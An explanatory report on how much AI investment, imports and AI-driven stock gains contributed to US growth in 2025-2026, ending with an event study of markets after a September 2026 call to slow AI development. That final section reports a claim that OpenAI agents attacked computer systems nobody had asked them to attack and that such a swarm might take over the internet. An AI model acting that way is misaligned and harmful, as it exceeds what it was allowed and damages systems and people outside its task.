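The US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026. To estimate AI's part in this, Soto and colleagues took four kinds of investment: software, computers and peripheral equipment, data center buildings, and power facilities. For each of them the main calculation is:

contribution = share of GDP in the previous quarter × growth during the quarter × 4

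Multiplying by four turns quarterly growth into an annual rate, and a small further term corrects for compounding.

They did the same for imports and exports of computers, peripherals and parts, and subtracted the difference. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reported the results in July 2026.

| Step | Percentage points | Share of 2.1% growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment before imports | 1.18 | 56% |
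| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.45 | −21% |
| Net contribution | 0.73 | 35% |

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has used a figure of 75 percent in arguments over AI policy. A share of that size for early 2026 requires AI investment to contribute 1.52 points of 2.0 percent total growth, or 76 percent. Not subtracting imports raises the Fed economists' share from 35 to 56 percent. Also counting enough other kinds of investment to bring the contribution to 1.52 points raises it to 72 percent, and using the slightly lower growth rate of 2.0 percent adds the last four points. So about half of the gap between 35 and 76 percent comes from imports, and most of the rest comes from the choice of categories.

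The 35 percent has a soft spot of its own. Trade statistics do not separate a server bound for a data center from a laptop bound for a student, so the Fed economists subtracted only part of the net imports. They scaled both imports and exports down by the ratio of capital goods to capital and consumer goods combined:

weight = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

This weight comes from trade in general, including clothes and toys. Computers are much more likely than the average import to end up as business investment, so the weight probably subtracts too little for imports. If the weight were 0.6, for example, removing it would raise the drag from 0.45 to 0.75 points and leave AI's net contribution at 0.43 points, or about 20 percent of growth. Under that assumption, the true figure should be between 20 and 35 percent, because some imported computers go to households.

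In the previous quarter, the last of 2025, the same investment categories contributed 0.75 points before imports, but net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. American companies were still buying a great deal of AI hardware, but nearly all of the extra equipment came from abroad.

### Why imports make the figures jump

AI-related products made up 23 percent of all US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023, according to research by the economist Michael Waugh that Axios reported. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, and many of the servers come from plants in Mexico and Vietnam. When American companies spend more on AI hardware, they also import more, which tends to cancel most of the hardware's contribution to US growth.

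Imports of AI equipment and the investment that offsets them can be recorded in different quarters. Suppose a distributor imports $1 billion of servers in March and a data center installs them in June. In the first quarter, imports and inventories each rise by $1 billion. In the second, equipment investment rises by $1 billion and inventories fall by the same amount. GDP is unaffected in both quarters, but an economist who compares only equipment investment with imports will find that AI reduced growth in the first quarter and raised it in the second.

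Tariffs made this problem worse. Imports of computers and peripherals grew at an annual rate of 236 percent in the first quarter of 2025, and S&P Global attributed part of the jump to importers rushing to bring goods in before new tariffs took effect. The administration later exempted most data center hardware, but importers could not count on that in advance. A low net figure for that quarter, such as the Bank of Italy economists' 0.3 points, may therefore partly reflect equipment stored in warehouses. Averaging over a year removes much of the distortion, which is a good reason to prefer Knightley's year-on-year method to any single-quarter figure.

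Inflation also complicates the estimate. Growth figures exclude it, so economists have to separate spending on more imported chips from spending on higher prices. US technology imports tripled in value in two years, to $60 billion a month, while chip prices surged. Knightley adjusted for the price increases using an index of what American producers charge for electronic components. If foreign suppliers' prices rose less than that index, real imports were larger than he estimated and AI's net contribution to growth was smaller.

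The true contribution in 2025 was nevertheless probably above zero. Subtracting all imported computers from AI investment removes too much, because offices and households buy some of them. Software, research and construction also add to domestic production, even when the hardware adds almost nothing. Carpinelli and colleagues also suspect that the official figures omit some of what American chip designers earn. When a company in Mexico builds a server around Nvidia chips, the import price includes Nvidia's large profit margin. The national accounts should record that margin as an American export of services, offsetting part of the import. If statisticians miss some of it, they subtract American earnings from American GDP. The same economists add that some servers may not be counted as investment, because statisticians can misclassify them as materials used up in production.

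These points support a contribution of a few tenths of a percentage point to growth in 2025, about the size of the Bank of Italy estimate. They don't support a share of growth anywhere near 92 percent. An estimate of zero is slightly too low, but it is closer than the estimates most people heard.

### Dividing by a small or changing total

Economists who agree on AI's contribution to growth can still report very different shares, because the government revises its estimate of total growth. In March 2026, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 0.7 percent. The Fed economists' estimate of AI's net contribution, 0.14 points, would have been 20 percent of that. The government has since lowered its growth figure to 0.2 percent, so the same 0.14 points would now be 70 percent.

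Average growth for the first half of 2025 has instead been revised up, from 1.6 to about 2.05 percent. The chart in Brown's article shows growth of 0.1 percent in the first quarter and 4.0 percent in the second, compared with the −0.6 and 3.8 percent available to Furman. If the contribution stayed at 1.5 points, Furman's 92 percent would fall to about 72 percent without any change in what companies spent on AI. The revisions probably changed the investment figures too, so an updated calculation could give a higher or lower share.

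Contributions in percentage points are steadier than shares of growth and a better guide to dependence. Most estimates that don't subtract imports put AI's contribution between 0.75 and 1.5 points, and most that do put it between 0.1 and 0.75. Losing half a point of growth is a real concern for a government, and a greater one when growth is 1 percent than when it is 4 percent, because the loss could then bring the economy close to recession. Shares roughly reflect this difference, but they also make AI look most important in quarters when the rest of the economy did badly for unrelated reasons.

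### What growth would have been without the boom

Furman warned against reading the 92 percent as the growth that AI caused. Without the boom, he reasoned, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown faster. He thought that "in very rough terms" this faster growth might have made up for about half of AI's 1.5-point contribution, which would leave a net effect of roughly 0.75 points. This figure is an experienced economist's guess, not the result of a model, and few people who quoted the 92 percent mentioned it.

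Imports should lower the loss further, a point that Menzie Chinn, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, discusses in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). If companies stopped buying imported servers, investment and imports would fall together, and the two changes would roughly cancel in GDP. Any further effect depends on multipliers, meaning how much total spending changes once people who earn more or less adjust their own spending. Losing an order for a Taiwanese server should do little harm because the order gives Americans little income, whereas an order for a data center's concrete shell in Ohio pays local workers, who spend most of their wages nearby. Construction is the smaller part of a data center's cost, but it probably matters more to American jobs than the equipment does. Chinn adds that falling share prices would also reduce household spending, an effect that investment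 figures don't include.

Halving an import-adjusted estimate to allow for Furman's point would probably go too far. Imported servers use few American workers, so an end to the orders would free few workers for other industries. The servers do still compete with those industries for American credit and electricity.

There is some evidence that AI spending has displaced other investment, which economists call crowding out. Business investment outside technology fell year over year for six straight quarters from late 2024 to early 2026, and Knightley thinks AI spending "effectively cannibalised" it. Dean Baker, a left-leaning economist, notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that investment in buildings other than data centers had been falling since the start of 2025, and that real spending on other equipment had barely risen in two years. He considers interest rates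 a less important cause than builders' difficulty finding workers and the rise in computer prices, which increased at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026 after falling for decades. Hospitals and small manufacturers that need new computers are competing with hyperscalers for chips.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), found that prices for software, and for memory chips and other data center inputs, had risen enough to raise headline inflation. Higher inflation gives the central bank a reason to keep interest rates high, which discourages borrowing by companies and homebuyers unconnected to AI.

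But the timing suggests that AI investment didn't cause all of the weakness in other investment. Other investment began to fall in late 2024, when hyperscalers were spending less than half of what they spent two years later, and most of the recent rise in mortgage rates came only in the autumn of 2026. A wave of chip factory construction ended as federal subsidies under the 2022 CHIPS Act wound down, and deportations reduced the supply of construction workers. Homebuilding was already weak because houses had become unaffordable. Tariffs raised costs for companies that did not get the exemptions data centers got. AI was probably one cause of the weakness, and its role seems to have grown over time.

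If so, the harm from losing AI investment depends on when it happens. In 2025 hiring was weak, and many of the workers and much of the credit freed by a fall in AI spending might have stood idle for a while. By late 2026 growth was rapid, inflation was 3.8 percent and builders were short of labor. Other industries could have absorbed more of those workers and that credit, and a slowdown in demand would have been more useful to the central bank. An orderly fall in AI spending would probably have done less harm to GDP in late 2026 than the same proportional fall a year earlier, even though the spending had become much larger. This comparison does not apply to a disorderly fall with a crash in share prices.

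### The third quarter of 2026

US growth reached 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and AI investment was at a record high, but the net contribution of that investment to growth was close to zero. *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Chinn, Econbrowser, 2026) compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors. After the government revised both upward, they were about equal, so the imports offset the investment. The comparison leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, though Chinn had found earlier that including data center construction made little difference in the years up to 2025.

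Analysts at the Russian firm Euler reached a compatible figure, estimating that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter (Kommersant, *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*, 2026). If investment in computers and software added about as much, it contributed roughly a third of growth before subtracting imports and almost none afterwards. This comparison is approximate because the two calculations cover slightly different goods.

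Tariffs may again have pushed the net figure below its true level. Euler's analysts linked the rise in imports to a 15 percent tariff that was due to take effect on December 4 on products of polysilicon, the raw material of chips. James Hamilton noted at Econbrowser that inventories were the big difference between the first estimate for the quarter and the quarter before. Some of those inventories could be chips and servers imported early. If so, the imports were subtracted from AI's net contribution when they arrived, while the matching gain in inventories was counted as growth from other sources. In that case, AI's net contribution should look unusually large once data centers install the equipment, probably in late 2026 or early 2027.

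It is hard to say that AI investment alone was sustaining the economy when it grew at 4.3 percent with so little net help from AI hardware, whatever the exact figure. Consumer spending alone contributed 2.78 percentage points. Baker objects that AI was behind much of that spending too, because wages had hardly risen after inflation and better-off households were spending their stock market gains. That argument is about household wealth, so it can be right even if building data centers adds nothing to GDP.

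AI's contribution to growth is also likely to shrink, because it depends on how fast spending rises. If the four largest hyperscalers spent $730 billion in 2026 and the same amount, after inflation, in 2027, their spending would add nothing to growth in 2027. In October 2026, *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, expected the boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. He thought AI investment would keep rising, but more slowly relative to GDP, while the effect of a 2025 tax break for equipment wore off. He also expected higher long-term interest rates, which he attributed partly to borrowing for AI, to reduce GDP by a cumulative 0.6 percent if they lasted.

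AI's contribution to growth could therefore disappear in 2027 even without a new safety rule. If Congress passed one that year, the companies it covered could easily blame it for a slowdown that forecasters had already expected.

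## Stock prices, household wealth and the cost of a reversal

Rising share prices have probably done more for the US economy than the construction of data centers has. They make households richer, and households spend part of the gain, much of it on services that Americans produce. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates both effects using the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy. Data center spending alone had raised the level of GDP, not its annual growth rate, by about 0.3 percent, and adding the stock market gains that came with it brought the total to about 0.6 percent. In the model, an end to the boom would roughly reverse these gains, but faster. Furman calls it "just one model", and some economists expect a crash to cost more than 2 percent of GDP.

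### How much of the stock market is AI

The most quoted figures on AI's role in the stock market come from Michael Cembalest, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management. His paper *The Blob* (Cembalest 2025) followed about 40 AI-related companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. About 30 were direct AI companies, and the rest were utilities and makers of capital equipment. Moneycontrol's *AI boom fuels 75% of S&P 500 gains since ChatGPT launch* reports that since November 2022 the group had accounted for 75 percent of the index's returns, 80 percent of its earnings growth and 90 percent of its growth in capital spending. Shares in the direct AI companies had risen 181 percent, compared with 25 percent for companies with no link to AI.

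*Abandon Ship!* (Cembalest, 2026) defines AI companies broadly. Its chart of the debts of direct AI stocks includes Apple, Tesla, Uber and Adobe alongside Nvidia and the hyperscalers. Much of the value of those first four companies has little to do with AI. The group also includes Intel, which had lost value since ChatGPT's launch, so Cembalest did not choose only stocks that had risen.

The results also depend on the starting date. The table gives the share of S&P 500 growth that came from 42 AI-related companies between each date and April 2026.

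| Starting date | Share prices | Earnings | Capital and research spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2022 | 76% | 87% | 75% |
| November 2023 | 68% | 105% | 83% |
| November 2024 | 81% | 99% | 88% |
| November 2025 | 42% | 193% | 84% |

A share above 100 percent means the combined earnings of all the other companies fell. Some of the AI companies' earnings were also paper gains, because Amazon and Alphabet counted increases in the value of their stakes in Anthropic as profit. Without those gains, earnings for the whole index would have grown about 16 percent in the first quarter of 2026 instead of 26 percent.

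Technology companies also produced much of the stock market's gains in the late 1990s, but Cembalest notes that their share of earnings and capital spending was much smaller then. The AI boom looks sounder by comparison because profits have risen along with share prices, but many of those profits come from AI capital spending itself. Cembalest judged in his September 2026 review, *Rear Window*, that earnings growth depended heavily on that spending continuing.

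Accounting rules make reported profits more dependent on AI capital spending. Suppose a hyperscaler buys $60 billion of servers that cost the supplier $20 billion to make. The supplier reports a $40 billion profit immediately. The hyperscaler spreads its cost over six years, at $10 billion a year, so the two companies' combined profit rises by $30 billion in the first year, before counting anything the servers earn. If the hyperscaler then stops buying, the supplier's profit disappears, but the hyperscaler still deducts $10 billion a year for five more years. A slowdown in spending would therefore reduce reported profits even if customers' use of AI did not fall.

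The popular claim that AI companies accounted for 80 percent of the gains in US stocks in 2025 comes from an October 2025 *Financial Times* column by Ruchir Sharma, the chair of Rockefeller International. Ma (2025), in *AI is becoming the 'magic fix' as America places 'one big bet'*, reported Sharma's conclusion that AI had better deliver, or the US economy and markets would "lose the one leg they are now standing on". Wilkins, in *The Entire Economy Now Depends on the AI Industry Not Fumbling*, repeated the 80 percent figure without naming the companies responsible for the gains.

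Estimates that name the companies, or at least limit their number, are lower. According to Voronoi's *Four AI Giants Drove Half of the 2025 U.S. Stock Market Rally*, Alphabet, Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft made up 49.7 percent of the S&P 500's gain in 2025 up to November 24, and the next six contributors added 13 percent. EconoFact's *Have AI-related companies driven stock gains since the launch of ChatGPT?* (2026) cites an RBC Wealth Management estimate that seven AI-oriented stocks produced more than half of the year's gains. Sharma's 80 percent is close to the 81 percent that Cembalest's 42 companies contributed after November 2024. Sharma's figure is plausible for a long list of companies, but too high for the few giants many readers probably had in mind.

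By October 2026, 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68 percent of the S&P 500's value, according to Bianco's (2026) *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, which uses Cembalest's classification. Of the earlier booms Bianco compared, only nineteenth-century railroads had reached a larger share.

Carbonaro (2026) reported in *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners* that the S&P 500 lost nearly 12 percent between October 6 and November 20, while Nvidia lost 47.5 percent and Meta and Alphabet each lost about a quarter. If other shares held steady, AI shares fell by about a quarter on average, and their weight in the index dropped to about 42 percent.

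It is unclear whether other shares would hold steady in a larger fall. Bianco found that AI shares and the rest of the index had recently tended to move in slightly opposite directions. If that continued, halving the value of AI companies would lower the index by at most about 24 percent. But investors in a panic often sell whatever they can, so the index could fall further.

### Who owns the shares

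Most Americans have some money in the stock market, but the richest own most of it. In a 2025 Gallup poll that Carbonaro cites, 62 percent of adults said they owned stock, directly or through investments such as retirement accounts. The richest 10 percent of households own about 88 percent of stocks and mutual funds, according to Federal Reserve data. The richest 1 percent alone hold more than half, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社 in *"互联网泡沫+次贷危机"，AI若暴雷美国经济真伤不起？* (2026).

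If share prices fell enough to cost American households $10 trillion, the richest 10 percent would lose about $8.8 trillion and everyone else $1.2 trillion. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so the average loss would be close to $700,000 for the richest 10 percent and about $10,000 for the rest. Many households would lose nothing because they own no shares.

Tens of millions of voters would therefore notice a crash in their retirement accounts, but most would lose far less than the executives and donors who have the best access to officials. The greater danger to most voters is losing a job or income when richer people spend less. Wilkins, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that the top 10 percent of earners account for half of all consumer spending. If they cut back, restaurants, builders and shops would have less work to offer people who own no shares. Structural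 power depends on this kind of damage to the wider economy, whereas complaints from wealthy shareholders are closer to instrumental power.

Foreign investors would also absorb some of the losses. Sharma put their share of the US market at 30 percent in 2025, after they bought $290 billion of American stocks in the second quarter. Their losses would hurt American consumption less than losses to American households would, but American companies could find it harder to raise capital if foreign investors took their money elsewhere.

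There was some evidence in autumn 2026 that officials were watching Nvidia closely. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, resigned after revelations about his personal relationships, and the company reappointed him less than two weeks later. The White House intervened in a board decision during the turmoil, a step Cailian Press (财联社) called unprecedented. Nvidia matters to national security as well as to share prices, so the intervention doesn't establish that officials were trying to protect household wealth.

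### How wealth changes spending

Economists usually measure the wealth effect in cents of extra annual spending for each extra dollar of wealth:

change in annual consumption = change in wealth × cents spent per dollar

In the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, the economist Josh Bivens uses this formula to estimate the damage from a fall in share prices. He starts from the price-earnings ratio, the amount investors pay for each dollar of companies' annual profit. It stood at about 40, higher than in 1929 and below only the dot-com peak. A return to 30, slightly above the average from 1989 to 2019, would lower share prices by a quarter if profits stayed the same. American households owned about $40 trillion of shares, so they would lose $10 trillion:

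$10 trillion × $0.02 = $200 billion a year, or 0.65 percent of GDP

Bivens thinks a loss of that size within one year would probably not push an otherwise healthy economy into recession, but he adds that the economy might have other weaknesses.

Knightley works in the other direction, from the gains that households have already made. Their financial assets rose from $109 trillion to $142 trillion in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch:

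$33 trillion × $0.015 = about $500 billion of extra spending in total

Spread over 14 quarters, that comes to about $36 billion a quarter, or $144 billion at an annual rate, which is 0.44 percent of GDP.

Bivens assumes that a household spends two extra cents every year for as long as it has the extra dollar of wealth, while Knightley assumes that it spends 1.5 cents in total over the three and a half years. With Bivens's assumption, Knightley's figures would mean that households were spending about $500 billion a year more by 2026 than they would have without the gains. That is about 1.5 percent of GDP, more than three times Knightley's estimate, and it would be at risk if the gains disappeared.

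The $33 trillion also includes gains unrelated to AI. JPMorgan economists Abiel Reinhart and Michael Feroli estimate that US households gained $5 trillion in one year from 30 AI stocks alone (Li, *JPMorgan Says 30 AI Stocks Added $5 Trillion to U.S. Household Wealth*). If households spend an extra two cents a year for each dollar of wealth they gain, that would raise annual spending by $100 billion, or about 0.3 percent of GDP.

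How much households spend out of each extra dollar of wealth depends on who gets it. Knightley cites a 2025 Federal Reserve paper that found the top fifth of households by income spent only 0.8 cents, while the other four-fifths spent about 7.5 cents. The paper's average was 2.6 cents in the period up to 2020, down from 3.5 cents between 1990 and 2005. Knightley lowered the figure to 1.5 cents because wealth had since become more concentrated. That average would imply that the top fifth received about 90 percent of the gains, which is plausible for shares, given who owns them, but less so for financial assets as a whole. This concentration means that most voters benefit less from the boom and that a crash would reduce total spending less.

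In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta considered falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent in the S&P 500 and projected substantial declines in consumption. The table applies the same falls to Bivens's figure of $40 trillion for household shareholdings and shows the resulting loss of annual spending, with its share of GDP in brackets.

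| Fall in share prices | Household loss | At 1 cent | At 2 cents | At 3 cents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | $10 trillion | $100 billion (0.3%) | $200 billion (0.65%) | $300 billion (1.0%) |
| 35% | $14 trillion | $140 billion (0.5%) | $280 billion (0.9%) | $420 billion (1.4%) |
| 50% | $20 trillion | $200 billion (0.65%) | $400 billion (1.3%) | $600 billion (1.9%) |

At one cent per dollar, even a halving of share prices costs no more than a 25 percent fall does at two cents.

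Economists disagree about which column is right. In *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, Baker (2026) uses the conventional estimate that households spend three cents of every dollar they gain in the market, but reports that Furman thinks they have spent only one cent since the pandemic. Furman reasons that consumption is not an especially large share of GDP, and that the share should have risen noticeably if the effect had been three cents.

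Baker suggests that the missing money may have gone into housing. The national accounts treat buying a home as investment, but a family that stretches to buy a bigger house may think of it as spending its stock market gains. If he is right, consumption figures understate the wealth effect, and a crash would do some of its damage in the housing market. Carbonaro quotes a California estate agent who says AI wealth is driving rapid growth in luxury housing in San Francisco, Atherton, New York and Miami, and who expects a bust to hit those markets hardest. This fits Baker's explanation, but a few expensive districts can't account for much of a national total.

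### Estimates of a reversal

A fall in share prices could slow the economy without being a crash, because rising household wealth has driven part of the recent growth in consumption. In Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), Menzie Chinn considered what would happen if real household wealth stayed flat in 2026. A fall of about 7 percent in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough for that to happen. Chinn relied on research by Bigot and Espic at the Banque de France, who attributed about half of 2025's 2 percent growth in consumption to rising wealth. If wealth stayed flat, consumption growth would be about one percentage point lower and GDP growth about two-thirds of a point lower.

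Chinn returned to the question in Econbrowser in November, after shares had fallen. He used a loss of about $3 trillion as his benchmark, assuming no recovery before the end of the year. At Bigot and Espic's 2.7 cents per dollar, that would reduce annual spending by about $80 billion, or a quarter of a percent of GDP. Consumption had grown 2.5 percent over the previous year, so Chinn concluded that the wealth effect alone would not make GDP shrink. He cautioned that a disorderly fall would also create uncertainty, which itself reduces spending.

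Baker's scenario is much worse. He assumes a 30 percent fall that destroys $24 trillion of stock wealth, which at three cents per dollar would cut annual consumption by $720 billion, more than 2 percent of GDP. He thinks this, together with a collapse in AI investment, would almost certainly cause a recession. But the $24 trillion is 30 percent of the whole $80 trillion market, including shares that foreigners own. If foreigners hold 30 percent of the market, American households would lose about $17 trillion and cut consumption by about $500 billion, or 1.6 percent of GDP. Even with foreign holdings excluded, Baker's figures imply that households own about $56 trillion of shares, so Bivens's $40 trillion may be too low for late 2026, and so may the losses in the table.

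Bivens also estimates how much a fall in capital spending would add to the wealth effect. From 2007 to 2019, investment in data centers, power, computing equipment, software and research contributed an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. In the first half of 2025 it contributed 0.76 points. He attributes only the difference, about 0.35 points, to AI, and notes that some of it was spent on imports. Adding the wealth effect and rounding up generously, he reaches a total of nearly 1 percent of GDP, which might be enough to cause a recession if it vanished quickly.

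Furman's estimate is lower partly because the Fed's model includes responses that simple multiplication leaves out. The Fed raises interest rates when a boom adds to demand, and it can cut them in a downturn to offset part of the damage. In September 2026, Cembalest reported that investors expected the Fed's policy rate to be a little above 3.8 percent in December, which would leave plenty of room to cut. But the Fed would find it harder to cut quickly with inflation at 3.8 percent.

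On these estimates, an orderly fall of about a quarter in share prices, combined with a slowdown in data center construction, would probably reduce GDP by between half a percent and 1 percent. A much larger loss would require a fall as deep as the dot-com crash, a wealth effect near the top of the estimated range, or a failure in the credit system. Even half a percent of GDP is roughly $150 billion a year.

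### Comparisons with 2000 and 2008

Share prices can collapse without causing a deep recession. After the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, the S&P 500 fell by nearly half and the technology-heavy Nasdaq by nearly 80 percent, but the recession was short and unemployment rose only moderately. The same percentage fall would do more damage now, because shares make up 35 percent of household net worth, up from 26 percent at the dot-com peak. If share prices halved today, household net worth would fall by 17.5 percent, compared with 13 percent then.

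But technology shares have less far to fall than they did after the dot-com boom, at least judged by how much they have risen. The Nasdaq-100 gained about 140 percent between ChatGPT's launch and May 2026, compared with 1,090 percent in the dot-com boom, according to LPL Financial's Jeff Buchbinder (Fortune, 2026).

The 2008 crisis was worse than the dot-com crash mainly because of housing and debt. Bivens calculates that a $10 trillion loss of stock wealth would be about half as large, relative to the economy, as the wealth Americans lost when house prices and then stock prices fell. Half of that earlier loss was in housing, where each dollar of wealth affects spending at least twice as much as a dollar of stock wealth, and perhaps three times as much. On those numbers, the $10 trillion loss would reduce consumption by between a quarter and a third as much as the earlier loss did.

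Debt determines whether losses spread. Dot-com companies raised most of their money by selling shares, so when they failed, the losses fell mostly on their shareholders. The housing boom was financed with debt secured by the houses. As house prices fell, borrowers defaulted, their lenders could no longer pay their own debts, and the losses passed from one institution to the next.

When Bivens made his assessment, companies were still paying for most AI investment out of their own cash flow, and he saw no sign of a similar chain. Since then, hyperscalers have borrowed much more. Cembalest counted almost $300 billion of new debt from five of them and Nvidia in the first eight months of 2026, including debt held by separate legal entities that the companies keep off their balance sheets. That equaled almost 70 percent of the long-term bonds the US Treasury issued over the same period. JPMorgan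 forecast $5.5 trillion in global AI capital spending through 2030, with $4.1 trillion in debt financing (Fortune, 2026).

Most hyperscalers could carry much more debt. In the spring of 2026, Oracle was the only one of the five largest that owed more relative to its earnings than the median S&P 500 company. The off-balance-sheet entities are a bigger worry. Cembalest explains that a hyperscaler can abandon a data center financed through one of them at an agreed cost that depends on demand at the time. In a slump, the hyperscaler could therefore stay solvent while the people who financed the building lost money.

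Many of those lenders are private-market funds, which raise money from rich individuals and institutions. The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets* notes that these funds do not rely on ordinary depositors, which makes a classic bank run less likely. It also warns that a heavily indebted power company could overextend itself to supply data centers. In late 2026 the AI boom still resembled the dot-com boom more than the housing bubble, but each year of heavy borrowing makes a 2008-style chain of defaults more plausible.

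Bivens argues that officials contained the 2008 financial crisis fairly quickly, but that cuts in public spending then prolonged the slump through the 2010s. A government that feared an AI crash could prepare by strengthening unemployment insurance and other programs that support spending in a recession. These programs would reduce the harm from a crash whether or not the government also passed safety rules.

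### How far a safety rule would have to move the market

All of these estimates assume a fall in share prices or investment, and the calculation is the same whether the cause is disappointing profits, a failed lender or a new law. The cost of a safety rule would also depend on how far the rule moved share prices and investment, which these estimates don't measure.

Suppose a rule made investors value AI companies 5 percent less and left other shares unchanged. If AI companies make up 49 percent of the $40 trillion of shares in Bivens's calculation, households would lose about $1 trillion. If they spent two cents less per year for each dollar lost, annual spending would fall by $20 billion, or 0.06 percent of GDP. The rule would have to cut the value of AI companies by about half to produce the $10 trillion loss in Bivens's scenario.

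A modest rule could set off a large fall in share prices if investors already doubted the boom. Chinn lists a change in expected policy among the things that could bring down AI shares, along with companies running short of financing for their plans. But in such a market a weak earnings report might have the same effect, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole loss to the rule.

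## Market reactions to proposed AI slowdowns and safety rules

The closest thing to a market test of a strict AI safety rule came on Monday, September 14, 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Chip shares fell by almost 6 percent, but the S&P 500 lost only half a percent, and shares in some of the companies that spend most on data centers rose. Investors seem to have expected a slowdown to reduce orders for AI equipment, but there is little sign that they expected it to do severe damage to the stock market as a whole.

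### How an event study works

Economists use an event study to estimate how a piece of news changed a company's value. They compare the company's actual return that day, meaning the percentage change in its share price, with the return they would normally expect given what the whole market did. The difference is the abnormal return. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the standard formula:

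abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The part in brackets is the expected return. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average daily return when the market is flat. Economists estimate both from about a year of daily prices, ending just before the event.

Nvidia fell 3.36 percent on September 14, and the S&P 500 fell 0.48 percent. If, for illustration, Nvidia's β were 1.8 and its α close to zero, its expected return would be −0.86 percent and its abnormal return −2.5 percent. If Nvidia often has abnormal returns of 2 percent in either direction on ordinary days, −2.5 percent could easily be chance.

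Averaging over many companies usually reduces the effect of chance, but it works less well when one piece of news hits a whole industry, because ten chipmakers that fall together on one day are closer to one observation than to ten. The choice of benchmark also matters. AI companies make up nearly half of the S&P 500, so if news about AI lowers the index, the formula treats part of the effect as an ordinary market fall. If shares outside AI rose 0.2 percent that day, for example, using them as the benchmark with the same β would change Nvidia's abnormal return from −2.5 to −3.7 percent.

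*Improving Regression-based Event Study Analysis Using a Topological Machine-learning Method* (2019) points out that even a large abnormal return doesn't show what caused it. To attribute the return to an event, an economist needs to know that investors had not expected the event and that nothing else important happened at the same time. Event studies also measure value to shareholders rather than investment, and a company's shares can rise because investors expect it to build less.

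### September 14, 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday, September 12, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argued that companies had to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and he feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

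Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed putting independent evaluators inside each AI company, with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei also wrote that pacing progress did not mean halting model training. *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX agreed with him. Altman promised evaluators the same access. President Trump dismissed the idea on Monday.

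Asian markets opened first. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7 percent in Tokyo, and the South Korean memory chip maker SK Hynix fell more than 6 percent. Yicai's *费城半导体指数大跌近6%* (2026) reported that Marvell was down nearly 9 percent and Nvidia more than 4 percent within minutes of the opening in New York.

Most of the morning figures in the table come from *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), published shortly before noon. Micron's morning figure is from Sunil, and the Nasdaq's is from *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026). The closing figures are from the Korean news site inews24, except for Micron's, which is from Xinhua's Chinese-language service.

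| Share or index | Morning | Close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Almost −6% | −5.86% |
| Nvidia | More than −3% | −3.36% |
| AMD | −5% to −6% | −4.40% |
| Intel | −5% to −6% | −5.59% |
| Marvell | −5% to −6% | −7.32% |
| Micron | About −7% | −5.25% |
| Nasdaq composite | −1.3% | −0.56% |

Among the hyperscalers, Alphabet was up almost 2 percent in the morning, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta 1.4 percent, while Amazon was down 1.6 percent. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that the communication services sector closed up 2.79 percent and technology closed down 1.67 percent. Alphabet and Meta dominate communication services, so both probably finished higher than they were in the morning. The Dow Jones closed down 0.29 percent and the S&P 500 0.48 percent, though more S&P 500 companies rose than fell.

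The 0.48 percent fall in share prices was a small loss for households. If they owned $40 trillion of shares, as Bivens assumed, they lost about $190 billion. If they cut spending by two cents for each dollar lost, they would spend about $4 billion less a year, or 0.01 percent of GDP.

But this is not the cost of a slowdown, because investors had only learned that one was somewhat more likely. Roughly:

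change in price = change in probability × effect if it happens

If the weekend's news raised the probability of a binding slowdown by 10 percentage points, the S&P 500's fall of 0.48 percent would imply that the index would lose about 5 percent if a slowdown were certain. If the probability rose by only two points, the implied loss would be 24 percent, close to Bivens's crash scenario. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that he doubted the slowdown was real, since no lab had announced a moratorium on training. If most investors agreed with him, the index's small fall is weak evidence that a real slowdown would cost little.

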